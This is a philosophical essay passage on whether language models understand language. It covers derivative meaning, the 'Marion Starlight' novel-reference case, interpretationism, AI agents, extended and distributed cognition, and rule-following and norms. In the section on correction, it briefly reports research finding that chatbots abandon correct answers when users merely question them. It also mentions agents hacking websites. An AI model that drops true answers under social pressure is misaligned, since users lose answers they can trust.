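Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their models of it and form new goals, whereas large models have no conception of truth and simply produce samples of text and images. They accept that a machine could have these abilities in principle. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. He argues that a model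 told to be an agent only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks fearing such systems makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues running wild.

Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which they leave behind for others to use. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. In Shalizi's view, language models give people access to stored intellect and have no intelligence of their own.

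He also retells a story about the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who by January 1956 had written a program for proving theorems but were still waiting for their computer. Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with one part of the program. Together they carried out the program and proved the theorems. This was a small, real version of Searle's gym, and Shalizi uses it to show how alike an organisation of people and an information-processing system can be. But the story also counts against his claim that language models do not reason. If a group of people following cards can prove a theorem, then calling something a social technology does not rule out that it reasons.

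### How a new sentence can have borrowed meaning

Unlike a library, a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before. If it only passes on what people have written, it is unclear where those sentences get their meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the cultural-technology view against this objection, then raise another that they consider harder.

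When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the marks on the page have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, which by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. A photocopy of the page has derivative meaning, because its marks are about Shakespeare only through their connection with the biographer's marks. Even if the page fell into a malfunctioning photocopier and was copied by accident, the copy would still be about Shakespeare. This distinction differs from the one between original and derived intentionality, which would count even the biographer's own page as derived.

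The simplest language model picks words at random from its training text, ignoring the words it has already produced. We can imagine it copying each word from a place where someone used it, so its "Shakespeare" refers to the poet. But its output is nearly always gibberish, and if it produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", this would be an accident, like a sentence blown into the sand by the wind. Each word would have derivative meaning but the sentence would have none, because nothing connects the order of the words to anything a person meant.

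A 999-word passage will rarely occur twice in the training text, so a model that looks at the previous 999 words before picking the next can only continue as the original writer did. It is in effect a photocopier, and its sentences have derivative meaning. A model that looks back only one or two words is a borderline case. It might write "Shakespeare wrote plays", but it would add "plays" because of "wrote", not "Shakespeare". Lederman and Mahowald think its longer sentences probably have no meaning as wholes.

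To explain how a new sentence can have derivative meaning, they imagine a program that replaces any name in a sentence with another name from its training text. From the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it clearly means something. The name comes from people who used it for Obama, and the grammatical structure comes from the biographer.

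A modern model combines far more sources, so something else must explain why its sentences make sense. Grammar is not enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model preserves the intelligibility of its training text. It writes intelligibly because people did, and if engineers had trained it on gibberish, it would presumably produce gibberish. The details of the mechanism do not matter to their argument, just as it does not matter which property of the ink a photocopier responds to. So it is no objection that a real model handles fragments of words and does not copy them from any particular page.

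Searle's view of computers left open whose mind contains the meaning of a sentence that neither the programmers nor the user thought of. This account helps because no single mind has to contain that meaning. But Lederman and Mahowald do not analyse intelligibility any further. Keeping a long text intelligible requires keeping track of who did what and what follows from it, and whether a model understands anything when it does this is part of the original dispute.

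### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who lived in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is recognisably Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name could not have got its reference from the training text. They call this the novel reference problem.

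In a stricter version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then discusses them, so the things the names refer to are new as well. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but left systematic tests to others.

If the model has no intentions, a person must supply the reference in some other way. Perhaps the people who rated the model's answers during later training connected its words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and they conjecture that these models could invent names too.

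The model's creators may have intended whatever it wrote to be meaningful. Similarly, a precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But two teams could build the same model, one to use as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred to Robespierre only when the first team's copy produced it.

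Perhaps the person who wrote the prompt intended the new name to refer to whoever the text described. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a program that feeds random words to the model and happens to produce their request. They judge that the name would still refer to Robespierre, even though nobody would have intended anything. This reply is weak because, by their own account, a string of random words is not a sentence, so the model would be answering a request that meant nothing. Few people have a reliable intuition about what the answer would refer to.

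Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising way to explain how a model's output could have meaning is to look to the reader, as Cappelen and Dever do. But they worry that a reader can understand a sentence in the sand equally well whether a person or the wind produced it, although only the person's sentence means anything. A defender of this approach could borrow a reply from Lederman and Mahowald's own account of photocopies, since the model's output, unlike the wind's, depends on sentences that people meant.

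The creators' and user's intentions together might also be enough for a name to refer to someone. Some hospitals use software that replaces patients' names with codes before researchers see the records. "Patient 14" then refers to a particular person because the people who set up the software meant the codes to work this way, even though the software itself has no intentions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a made-up name has set up something similar. But the hospital's software is given a particular patient's name to replace, whereas nobody told GPT-4 whom to describe.

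GPT-4 may have started with a vague idea of a French revolutionary and settled on Robespierre only as it added details. The famous pamphlet in support of the third estate sounds more like the work of Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived Robespierre by four decades. Researchers could test this by stopping the description after each sentence and asking the model, many times over, who Marion Starlight is. If the answers varied until late in the text, the model probably did not start out intending to describe Robespierre.

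### When a good explanation is enough

Lederman and Mahowald think a simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, this would be evidence that the model has real intentions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it is rational and has them. A good explanation has to be simpler than the alternatives and still predict what the system would do in a wide range of circumstances.

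Gravity explains why an apple falls at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. But explaining why a woman buys coffee by describing her cells would be absurdly complicated. If we suppose that she wants coffee and believes the café sells it, we can explain her purchase and also predict that she will leave if the coffee machine is broken. In the same way, if we suppose that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can predict what it will say when someone asks where Marion Starlight grew up. An interpretationist can attribute that intention to GPT-4 without knowing how the model works inside or whether it is conscious.

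Many philosophers reject interpretationism, but Lederman and Mahowald only need it to have some chance of being true. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose you give interpretationism a probability of 0.2. If it is true, you think the Starlight case raises the probability that models have intentions from 0.5 to 0.8. If it is false, you think the probability stays at 0.1 either way. Your overall probability that models have intentions is then

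before: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

after: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

So the case is some evidence, though not much, even for someone who doubts the theory. The conclusion is also limited, because Lederman and Mahowald attribute beliefs and desires to rabbits and spiders as well, and they leave open whether language models understand language.

Someone who thinks models are only cultural technologies could accept the account of derivative meaning but deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Other philosophers deny that any of a model's text has meaning. A disadvantage of both replies is that they treat apparently meaningful text as meaningless. A third possibility is that the text has meaning only in the way that smoke means fire. But Lederman and Mahowald could not work out what the text would be a sign of, especially when the name is new.

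It may be better to reject interpretationism itself. Traders say that the market expects interest rates to fall, and this can be a simple and successful way to predict prices. Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets have intentionality, and most people would agree. An interpretationist has to accept that markets have beliefs or explain why this case is different.

Alternatively, the intention may belong only to a character. Farrell and colleagues describe chatbots as the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit, invented agents that people use to pass on information. Peter's behaviour makes sense if he wants Mr McGregor's vegetables, but no actual rabbit has this desire. However, we can't find out from the book what Peter would do in a situation that Beatrix Potter never described, whereas a chatbot can keep answering new questions in character without an author deciding each answer. This difference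 matters to interpretationists because they care about behaviour in new circumstances.

### Agents that check their work

The AI agents of 2026 are even less like books. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from there. A programming agent can change code, run tests, read the error messages and revise the code, and can repeat this for hours. Some agents also store notes for later. Underwood, in *The marionette theater of AI*, compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who relies on notes because he cannot form new memories. Like him, they sometimes fail to write things down.

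These agents have some of the abilities that Gopnik and her colleagues said were missing. The error message depends on whether the program works, not on what people have written about similar programs, so it can show that the agent's last attempt was wrong. An agent that changes one thing, measures the effect and uses the result to choose its next change is running a small experiment. It still lacks some of what people have. Users normally set its goals, and what it learns usually stays in its notes rather than in the model, because developers retrain the largest models only at long intervals. These limits don't stop it from being an agent, since a human employee can also follow someone else's instructions and depend on notes.

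An interpretationist should find this more persuasive than Marion Starlight. If we suppose the agent is trying to make the tests pass, we can predict that it will respond differently to a different error message. Shalizi can still say that the model is only producing text likely to follow the text so far, but concluding from this that the agent isn't trying to do anything would repeat the Redescription Fallacy.

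Defenders of the cultural-technology view have changed what they say. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that language models were not reasoning or planning systems. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay first published in *The Economist* in October 2026, Shalizi and Farrell acknowledge that agents now solve major open problems in mathematics and hack into websites, and that this is awkward for sceptics who call them stochastic parrots.

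In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) argues that AI does more than repeat what people have said, but is not an individual intelligence in the making. He and Shalizi compare it to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great. They see AI as a new epic that contains a huge amount of practical knowledge as well as heroes and monsters, and that can act out its own story in the world. According to Farrell, what the model has learned is still intellect in Barzun's sense, not the living intelligence of the people who produced it.

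This is a large concession, because songs and catalogues depend on people to act. Homer's songs could not have conquered Persia without Alexander and his army, and a card catalogue needs a reader who wants a book. If a model can act without such a person, it is no longer much like a song or a catalogue, and the comparison gives us less reason to deny that it is an agent. Lederman and Mahowald had warned that if the cultural-technology view could explain new behaviour only by claiming less and becoming more complicated, we should prefer a simpler explanation in terms of the model's own states.

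Farrell and Shalizi may still be right about where an agent's abilities come from. But people also get most of their abilities from their culture, and they are still agents. For example, people who could never have invented the alphabet can use it to write something new.

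## Could the understanding belong to the model together with human practice?

We credit a student with understanding a theorem even though other people invented the mathematics and the language she learned it in. With a language model, it is less clear where the credit belongs. Defenders of the systems reply thought Searle looked for understanding in too small a part of the room. Looking for it in the model alone may be the same mistake if the model is part of a larger system that includes the people who wrote its training text or the user who types the question.

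### Five candidates

When a chatbot gives a sensible answer about hamburgers, at least five things might be what understands the question:

- the stored parameters
- the running model
- the character that the model produces
- the model together with its user
- the model together with the linguistic practice behind its training text, meaning the activity of a community that uses, teaches and corrects a language while dealing with the world

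The parameters must contain whatever the model has learned, because they are all that training changes. But parameters stored on an unplugged disk don't do anything. We say that a woman in a dreamless sleep still understands English, because she would answer if we woke her. The stored parameters are more like a musical score, because they can't produce an answer until another program reads them and does the arithmetic.

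The running model does that arithmetic, and researchers have changed its answers by changing its vectors partway through, so it is the natural place to look for a mechanism. Deciding what counts as one running model is harder. A company may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines, and one machine may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks that the search for a physical location fails, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

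Only some knowledge plausibly belongs to a conversation. If a user mentions her peanut allergy, perhaps only that conversation contains the fact. The knowledge that satay sauce usually contains peanuts is available in every conversation with the same model, so it belongs more naturally to the model. Other abilities appear only when engineers add software around the model. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Language models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once the software added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

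Most users would probably say that the character understands, since it seems to be the one answering. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends this answer, starting with the example of two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, where players speak and act for invented characters. It takes an interpretationist view, on which a character is a minded entity that exists within the conversation and can remain the same character even if several models take turns producing it. A chatbot character depends much less on its user's imagination than Wilson does in the film *Cast Away*. Wilson is a volleyball, and Chuck, the stranded man who talks to it, has to imagine everything it says.

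However, a character can lack the understanding needed to play it. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to play a pupil who doesn't understand fractions. The pupil adds the tops and bottoms separately, so 1/2 plus 1/3 becomes 2/5. Choosing such a realistic mistake takes some grasp of fractions, or at least of how pupils go wrong with them, and the pupil has neither. Conversely, a character introduced as the world's best heart surgeon knows no more about hearts than the model does.

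The remaining candidates include people, who certainly understand things, so it is hard to say what the model has to do with any understanding we find in these candidates.

### The practice as a larger room

The widest candidate is the model together with human linguistic practice. This enlarges the systems reply, with the model taking the place of the man in Searle's Chinese room and the system now including cooks, diners and reviewers. Searle's usual answer, that the man could memorise the rest of the system, doesn't work here because no one could memorise all of human practice. And no one doubts that the people in this system know what hamburgers are.

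The claim that understanding belongs to the model together with human practice is too easy to satisfy if it only means that the combination contains understanding, since the people involved already understand. A car park with people in it also contains understanding, whether or not it has a ticket machine. For the claim to be informative about language models, it has to mean that the model's answers express an understanding that the whole practice has.

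This fails for answers that nobody knew. Suppose a programmer gives a model a new program that keeps crashing, and the model finds the fault. Nobody had understood why that program crashed, so human practice contained no such understanding for the model to express. It did contain much knowledge about programming, but something had to apply that knowledge to this program. Human practice also can't explain why one model succeeds where another fails. GPT-2 learned from the writing of much the same community as current models did, yet it would have failed at this task, so the difference must lie in the models.

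The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made a more general objection to views that extend the mind beyond the head. They argued that these views rest on a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a process because it affects the process. In a thermostat, for example, the room's temperature controls how much a metal strip bends, but the bending takes place in the strip. Similarly, human practice shaped the model's parameters, but it doesn't follow that the practice is part of the process that now produces the model's answers.

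So we have to distinguish where an ability came from and what it now consists of. Some things are defined partly by their cause, even though the cause is not part of them. Donald Davidson's example was sunburn. Damaged skin counts as sunburned only if the sun caused the damage, and exactly the same damage from a lamp would not be sunburn. If externalists are right, reference works the same way. The word "hamburger" in a model's output refers to hamburgers because of how the word got there, even though that history is not part of the model.

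### If every speaker vanished

If every speaker of every language vanished the day after training ended but the computers kept running, the model could still answer a question left in the queue, such as what a hamburger usually comes in. With the same parameters, question and random choices, it would give the same answer as before. Living speakers therefore contribute nothing to producing the answer once the question has arrived. If understanding consists in whatever produces good answers, then either it was in the model all along or it did not exist anywhere.

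The case doesn't settle what the words refer to. On the historical accounts, "hamburger" would still refer to hamburgers after the speakers disappeared, because their disappearance would not change the past. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if someone has the right kind of intentions, that models lack these, and that deference to a community cannot replace them. On their view, the disappearance would also make no difference, because the output meant nothing even while people were reading it.

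Losing the speakers would matter most when the use of a word needed correcting. Suppose the automatic factories start growing patties from cells, and the model calls these hamburgers too. A living community could argue about whether that was right and eventually settle it. If later models learned from the output of earlier ones, the word might drift until it covered anything in a bun. We could call this a mistake by the standards of the old practice, but nobody would be left to apply those standards or to decide that the new use was acceptable.

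Now suppose that one woman survives. She can still walk into an empty restaurant, read the menu and know what it offers, so her understanding doesn't depend on living speakers either. If she starts to confuse two words, nobody will correct her. In these respects she is in the same position as the model. Unlike the model, she can compare the menu with what is in the freezer, but this advantage comes from her eyes and hands and has nothing to do with whether she inherited her language.

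### What a child inherits

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that people acquire their most distinctive mental abilities from others. He said each of these abilities appears twice in a child's development, first between people and later within the child. His example was pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away. The mother sees the outstretched arm, takes it as a request and fetches the object. At first, only the mother treats the movement as a gesture. The baby gradually learns how she responds and begins to use the movement to get that response. Vygotsky also held that children's habit of talking to themselves aloud develops into silent verbal thinking.

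Later research has supported the idea that people need other people's inventions to develop some kinds of understanding. Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, after schools brought them together. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults from the first group of signers did worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. The older group also had fewer signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking. When tested again about two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better. The study was small, and the two extra years of conversation might also explain the improvement. But if the signs did help, younger people contributed to the understanding of an older signer who passed the second test, although that understanding still belonged to the older signer.

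The same reasoning has to apply to a model. If its abilities are not its own because they came from others, then people who were taught to read don't have their own ability to read either. A critic who accepts that people's inherited abilities are their own but denies this of the model has to show a difference in how the model inherited its abilities.

Children and models do learn language differently. Children hear well under 100 million words in their first ten years, whereas SmolLM3, a small model, learned from more than 100,000 times as many tokens. Children also learn words while looking at, grabbing and eating what the words name, often with an adult attending to the same thing. These differences may be good reasons to think that children understand more, or understand differently. But the quantity of text shows that models learn inefficiently, and their lack of contact with things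 is the grounding problem again. Neither shows that an ability is borrowed just because others had it first.

### Notebooks and chatbots

The user is more plausibly a current part of the system than the people who wrote the training text, because the user is present during the conversation. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and sets off. Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

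They did not think that every reference book belongs to its reader's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because of four features:

1. He always has it with him and rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
2. He can find the information easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds.
4. The information is there because he once consciously accepted it.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last one was necessary.

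A chatbot on a phone can easily meet the conditions about access, but the condition of automatic trust is harder to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that users should check what a model tells them, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this would make the chatbot part of a gullible user's mind but not a careful user's. The condition may be too strict, since people don't automatically trust their own memories either when a lot depends on them. The paper prefers the idea of an "AI extender", which adds to a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust, but can also weaken the ability it extends. The last condition is also hard for a chatbot to meet, since most of what it produces has never passed through the user's mind before.

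Clark welcomes the comparison. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he describes building hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources as basic human nature. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that models can get closer to a user's intentions than earlier tools did. A writer using pen and paper remained the organised centre of the activity, but software that finishes a sentence as someone types may supply part of what the writer ends up meaning.

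The model can also be in Otto's position, with external files as its notebook. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a model with an indexed store of files as a new cognitive system, which can reason far more efficiently than the model alone. The system works only if the model consults the files. If it ignores them because it "already knows" the answer, it relies on its parameters instead.

None of this yet shows that a user and a model together understand something that neither understands alone. A woman who knows no Chinese could conduct a business correspondence in it by pasting each letter into a chatbot and sending back whatever it writes. Even if she always has her phone with her, finds it easy to use and trusts it completely, she is in almost exactly the position of Searle's man, and it would be strange to say that she believes what the letters state. Otto can read his note and go to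 53rd Street, but she can only pass a Chinese sentence on. If the chatbot also explains each letter in English and she decides how to reply, the partnership improves a great deal, because she now understands the letters.

In other cases the user helps the model to understand, or at least to answer well. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, points out that users must construct the context of a conversation for the model as well as for themselves. A cook who asks how long to fry "these" has to say what they are and how thick they are. She then deserves part of the credit for a good answer, just as a patient who describes the symptoms clearly may deserve some of the credit for a doctor's correct diagnosis. But we don't usually conclude that the doctor and the patient together understand medicine.

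Adams and Aizawa also objected that real cognition involves content that doesn't come from other minds, whereas Otto's notes are about the museum only because of the conventions of written English. This is a reasonable point about notes, but it can't settle the dispute about language models, which is partly about whether their internal states have only such derived content.

Some philosophers would extend the mind much further than a phone. Putnam's speakers rely on experts to know which trees are elms, and Kripke's chains of use run through people the speaker has never met. These people seem too distant to be parts of the speaker's mind, but Cappelen and Dever reply in *Making AI Intelligible* that this is not obvious, because Clark and Chalmers allow that something can be part of a mind to a small degree, or only in some contexts. One could then say that human practice is slightly part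 of a model's mind, but it would be part of everyone's mind in the same sense, so the claim would not help to decide what understands.

### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how the crew of a US Navy ship worked as a group to compute the ship's position when sailing near land. Sailors on either side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks and reported them by telephone. Another man wrote the numbers down, and a plotter drew a line on the chart through each landmark. The ship was where the lines crossed. No one needed to see both the landmarks and the chart to do his job.

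On one occasion the ship's gyrocompass failed as it was entering harbour. The crew could now measure only the angle between the ship's heading and each landmark, and had to calculate the true direction as

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

where deviation corrects for the magnetism of the ship and variation for the difference between magnetic north and true north. With invented figures of 350, 2, 14 and 45 degrees, the total is 411, and subtracting a full circle of 360 gives 51 degrees. The heading and its two corrections are the same for every landmark sighted at that moment. For three landmarks, someone who starts afresh each time has to do nine additions, but someone who works out the shared part once needs only five. Hutchins found that the men gradually came to divide up the sums in a way that took advantage of this, before any of them had worked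 out that it was the better arrangement.

The crew therefore solved a problem and even improved the method as a group. Hutchins concluded from such cases that a whole, such as the Chinese room, can have cognitive abilities that the person inside it lacks. He thought early AI researchers had taken a model of people working with symbols on paper, removed the people, and mistaken the result for a model of what goes on in one person's head.

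Saying that the crew understood where the ship was is a further claim. The plotter certainly did, because he knew what the mark on the chart stood for. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another without knowing what the numbers stand for. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. A character in the story concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. This doesn't follow from the students' ignorance, for the reason Copeland gave about the man and the room. But the correct translation doesn't show that the stadium understood Portuguese, either.

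The ship's crew has a better claim to understanding than the stadium because it can notice errors. If the three lines on the chart don't nearly meet, someone measures again. The students in the stadium could have produced nonsense without anyone noticing. But the crew can check its results because its members understand parts of the task, so the example is weak evidence for an understanding that belongs only to the group.

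The people who wrote a model's training text are much more like the surveyors who made a ship's chart, possibly long before the ship was built, than like the ship's crew. Most never knew about one another, and none of them is checking the answer the model is giving now. The crew's present calculation includes the chart but not the surveyors. By the same reasoning, the system that answers the question includes the parameters but not the people whose writing shaped them.

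### Following a rule

So far the candidates have been mechanisms or collections of people and things. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to look for understanding, because understanding means taking part in a practice. A person can be a goalkeeper only in a game with rules and other players, but the rest of the game isn't part of the goalkeeper. If understanding is similar, the model's understanding might depend on human practice but still belong to the model alone.

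The view comes mainly from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil who learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely says that this is going on in the same way. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits the teacher's rule, but it also fits the rule of adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. Giving the pupil another rule for interpreting the first one raises the same problem.

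Kripke's version, from 1982, uses addition. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If this person now answers "125" to 68 + 57, what makes that answer correct, given what they meant by "plus" until now? Their disposition to answer "125" can't make it correct, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. The same question arises for a network. If a model adds small numbers correctly but gets very large ones wrong, we could say that it adds imperfectly or that it performs some other operation perfectly. Its parameters determine its outputs, but they contain no label marking some of those outputs as errors.

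Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule is a practice. Being right has to differ from thinking one is right, and on a common reading only a community can supply that difference. This doesn't mean our lone survivor stops following rules. Kripke says that when we describe Robinson Crusoe as following a rule, we apply our community's standards to him. It is not clear why we couldn't apply them to a language model as well.

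In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom explains understanding through the way members of a community hold one another to what they say. Suppose a waiter tells a customer that the hamburger contains no nuts. He is now committed to this and to its consequences, for instance that someone with a nut allergy can eat it. He is entitled to say it if he has asked the kitchen. The customer keeps track of these commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping, and can demand reasons or hold him to what he said. On this account, grasping a concept means knowing what using it commits you to and what entitles you to use it, so a parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things doesn't grasp the concept red. It doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over can't be green.

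Language models are nearly the opposite of this parrot. A text-only model can't respond to a red thing, but it can usually explain what follows from something being red. If having commitments only required drawing the right inferences, current models would do well.

### Traces of norms

Mirco Sambrotta argues in *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2025) that drawing the right inferences is not enough. Restating the argument in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026), Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from behaving as if one were following it. Someone who follows a rule treats it as a standard they could fail to meet. A model reproduces the regularities that rule-following people left in their writing. Sambrotta concludes that a model's answers only simulate assertions, because it makes no commitment in giving them, however well it offers reasons or takes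 back what it said.

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, starts from the same philosophers and reaches a much more favourable view of models. He argues that "this is a dog" means something and "tkr br drkg" does not because a community has norms for using the first and none for the second. In his view, no further link between words and things is necessary. People who follow these norms leave recognisable patterns in their writing, so a model can learn the norms from the patterns, and with them the meanings.

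Gubelmann applies this to Bender and Koller's octopus. He supposes that it also taps a cable between two other islanders, C and D, who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. After listening long enough, the octopus could give A excellent advice without ever having encountered a stick. On his view, it needed more conversation rather than a different kind of input. His account predicts that there is no principled limit to how well models can use language, and he thinks their progress since 2020 supports it.

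That progress counts against Bender and Koller's forecasts but not against their definition of meaning. Gubelmann also argued that the grounding problem can't arise inside models, because nothing in them works like a symbol. He said he would have to reconsider if research found good reasons to think otherwise, and the symbol-like intermediate representations that Keller and Eisenmann describe may be one.

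Gubelmann and Sambrotta conflict less than they seem to. Gubelmann gives a good explanation of how a model could know the norms, while Sambrotta asks whether the norms apply to it. These are separate questions, since an anthropologist who reads a village's letters can learn what counts as a marriage proposal there without being able to propose to anyone. Gubelmann also leaves open whether models can understand meaning.

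Sambrotta's distinction also has to hold for people, and it may not be visible in how their brains work. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people as pattern completers, much like language models, who follow norms by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one. If something like this is true, predicting patterns doesn't by itself rule out following a rule. This fits the suggestion in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) that what participants in a practice experience as norms may look like dispositions from outside. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, accordingly holds that an AI system belongs among the players of the game of giving and asking for reasons if it can play it.

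Whether models can play it is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far is thin. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked one Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then challenged its answer, partly by supposing a finding that contradicted one of its assumptions. In one short answer, the model stayed coherent and talked about revising its view, but did not clearly take responsibility for what it withdrew.

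Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether the reasons a model gives are connected to what it does. When the model chose settings to make programs run faster, its choices worked 31 percentage points more often than its explanations matched the measurements. When it tuned the training of a neural network, its explanations were right 90 per cent of the time, but its changes helped only 60 per cent of the time. Someone who gives reasons should normally act on them, so this counts against the model. But these are only two tasks, and people also act successfully for reasons they describe wrongly.

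### Does correction hold a model to anything?

People and programs constantly correct language models during training. An algorithm adjusts the parameters after every batch of text, and raters prefer some answers to others. Sambrotta says that this falls short of the correction a child receives, because it only changes how probable the model's words are. When we tell a child that she has used a word wrongly, we treat her as having made a commitment that she must answer for.

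This contrast is too sharp for very young children. Parents correct a toddler who calls a horse a dog long before she can be held responsible for what she says. Adults treat her as a participant before she is one, as in Vygotsky's example of pointing, and this helps her to become one. Correction can therefore help a learner acquire commitments she doesn't yet have. The real difference is that the child later defends her own use of words and corrects other people's, and they expect her to remember what she promised.

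Correction in conversation looks more like the human case, because the model apologises and gives a different answer when a user objects. But being answerable for a claim includes standing by it when the objection is bad. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that the chatbots of the time often abandoned correct answers when users merely questioned them. A waiter who said that the hamburger contained nuts, but changed his mind whenever a customer looked disappointed, would not be vouching for what he said. A model that gave way to good objections and resisted bad ones would at least behave as a committed speaker should.

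It is also unclear who makes the commitment when a chatbot asserts something. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Sambrotta denies that chatbots usually assert things on someone else's behalf, because there is usually no identifiable person or organisation whose assertion it would be. Air Canada's chatbot is an exception, but his argument is plausible for a general-purpose chatbot that helps with homework. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr, 2025) presents a dilemma: either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility that applies to them.

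The gap affects the people who rely on the answers. Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argues that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, their outputs can give us reasons for belief only in limited circumstances. Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, reports that the philosopher Pete Wolfendale compares the outputs to rumours. A rumour has meaning, and we can question it and try to trace it, although nobody in particular may vouch for it.

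An AI agent that keeps notes comes closer to being a speaker whom others can hold to what it has said. If a user corrects it on Monday and it records the correction, she can remind it on Friday and expect it to comply. It can also point out that her new instructions contradict her earlier ones, which is a simple form of scorekeeping. Fenoglio (*Asymmetric Communication*, 2026) would still say that only the human is bound by norms. He holds that no behaviour could show otherwise, because being bound by norms is a position in a practice rather than a capability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

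This is a plausible account of who can make a promise, but it has a strange consequence when applied to understanding. A model could begin to understand overnight because a law or custom changed, even though its parameters and answers stayed the same. People acquire the right to sign a contract this way when they turn eighteen, but nobody comes to understand a story about a burned hamburger this way.

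## How far can models go beyond the human language they learned from?

Language models learn from text that people wrote. If a model only passes on what those people wrote, it should deteriorate without new human writing, and it should never solve a problem that none of them could solve. Engineers have trained models on the models' own output, on problems the models created for themselves, and on text from before a particular year. In 2026, models proved famous conjectures that nobody had been able to prove.

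### Learning from a model's own writing

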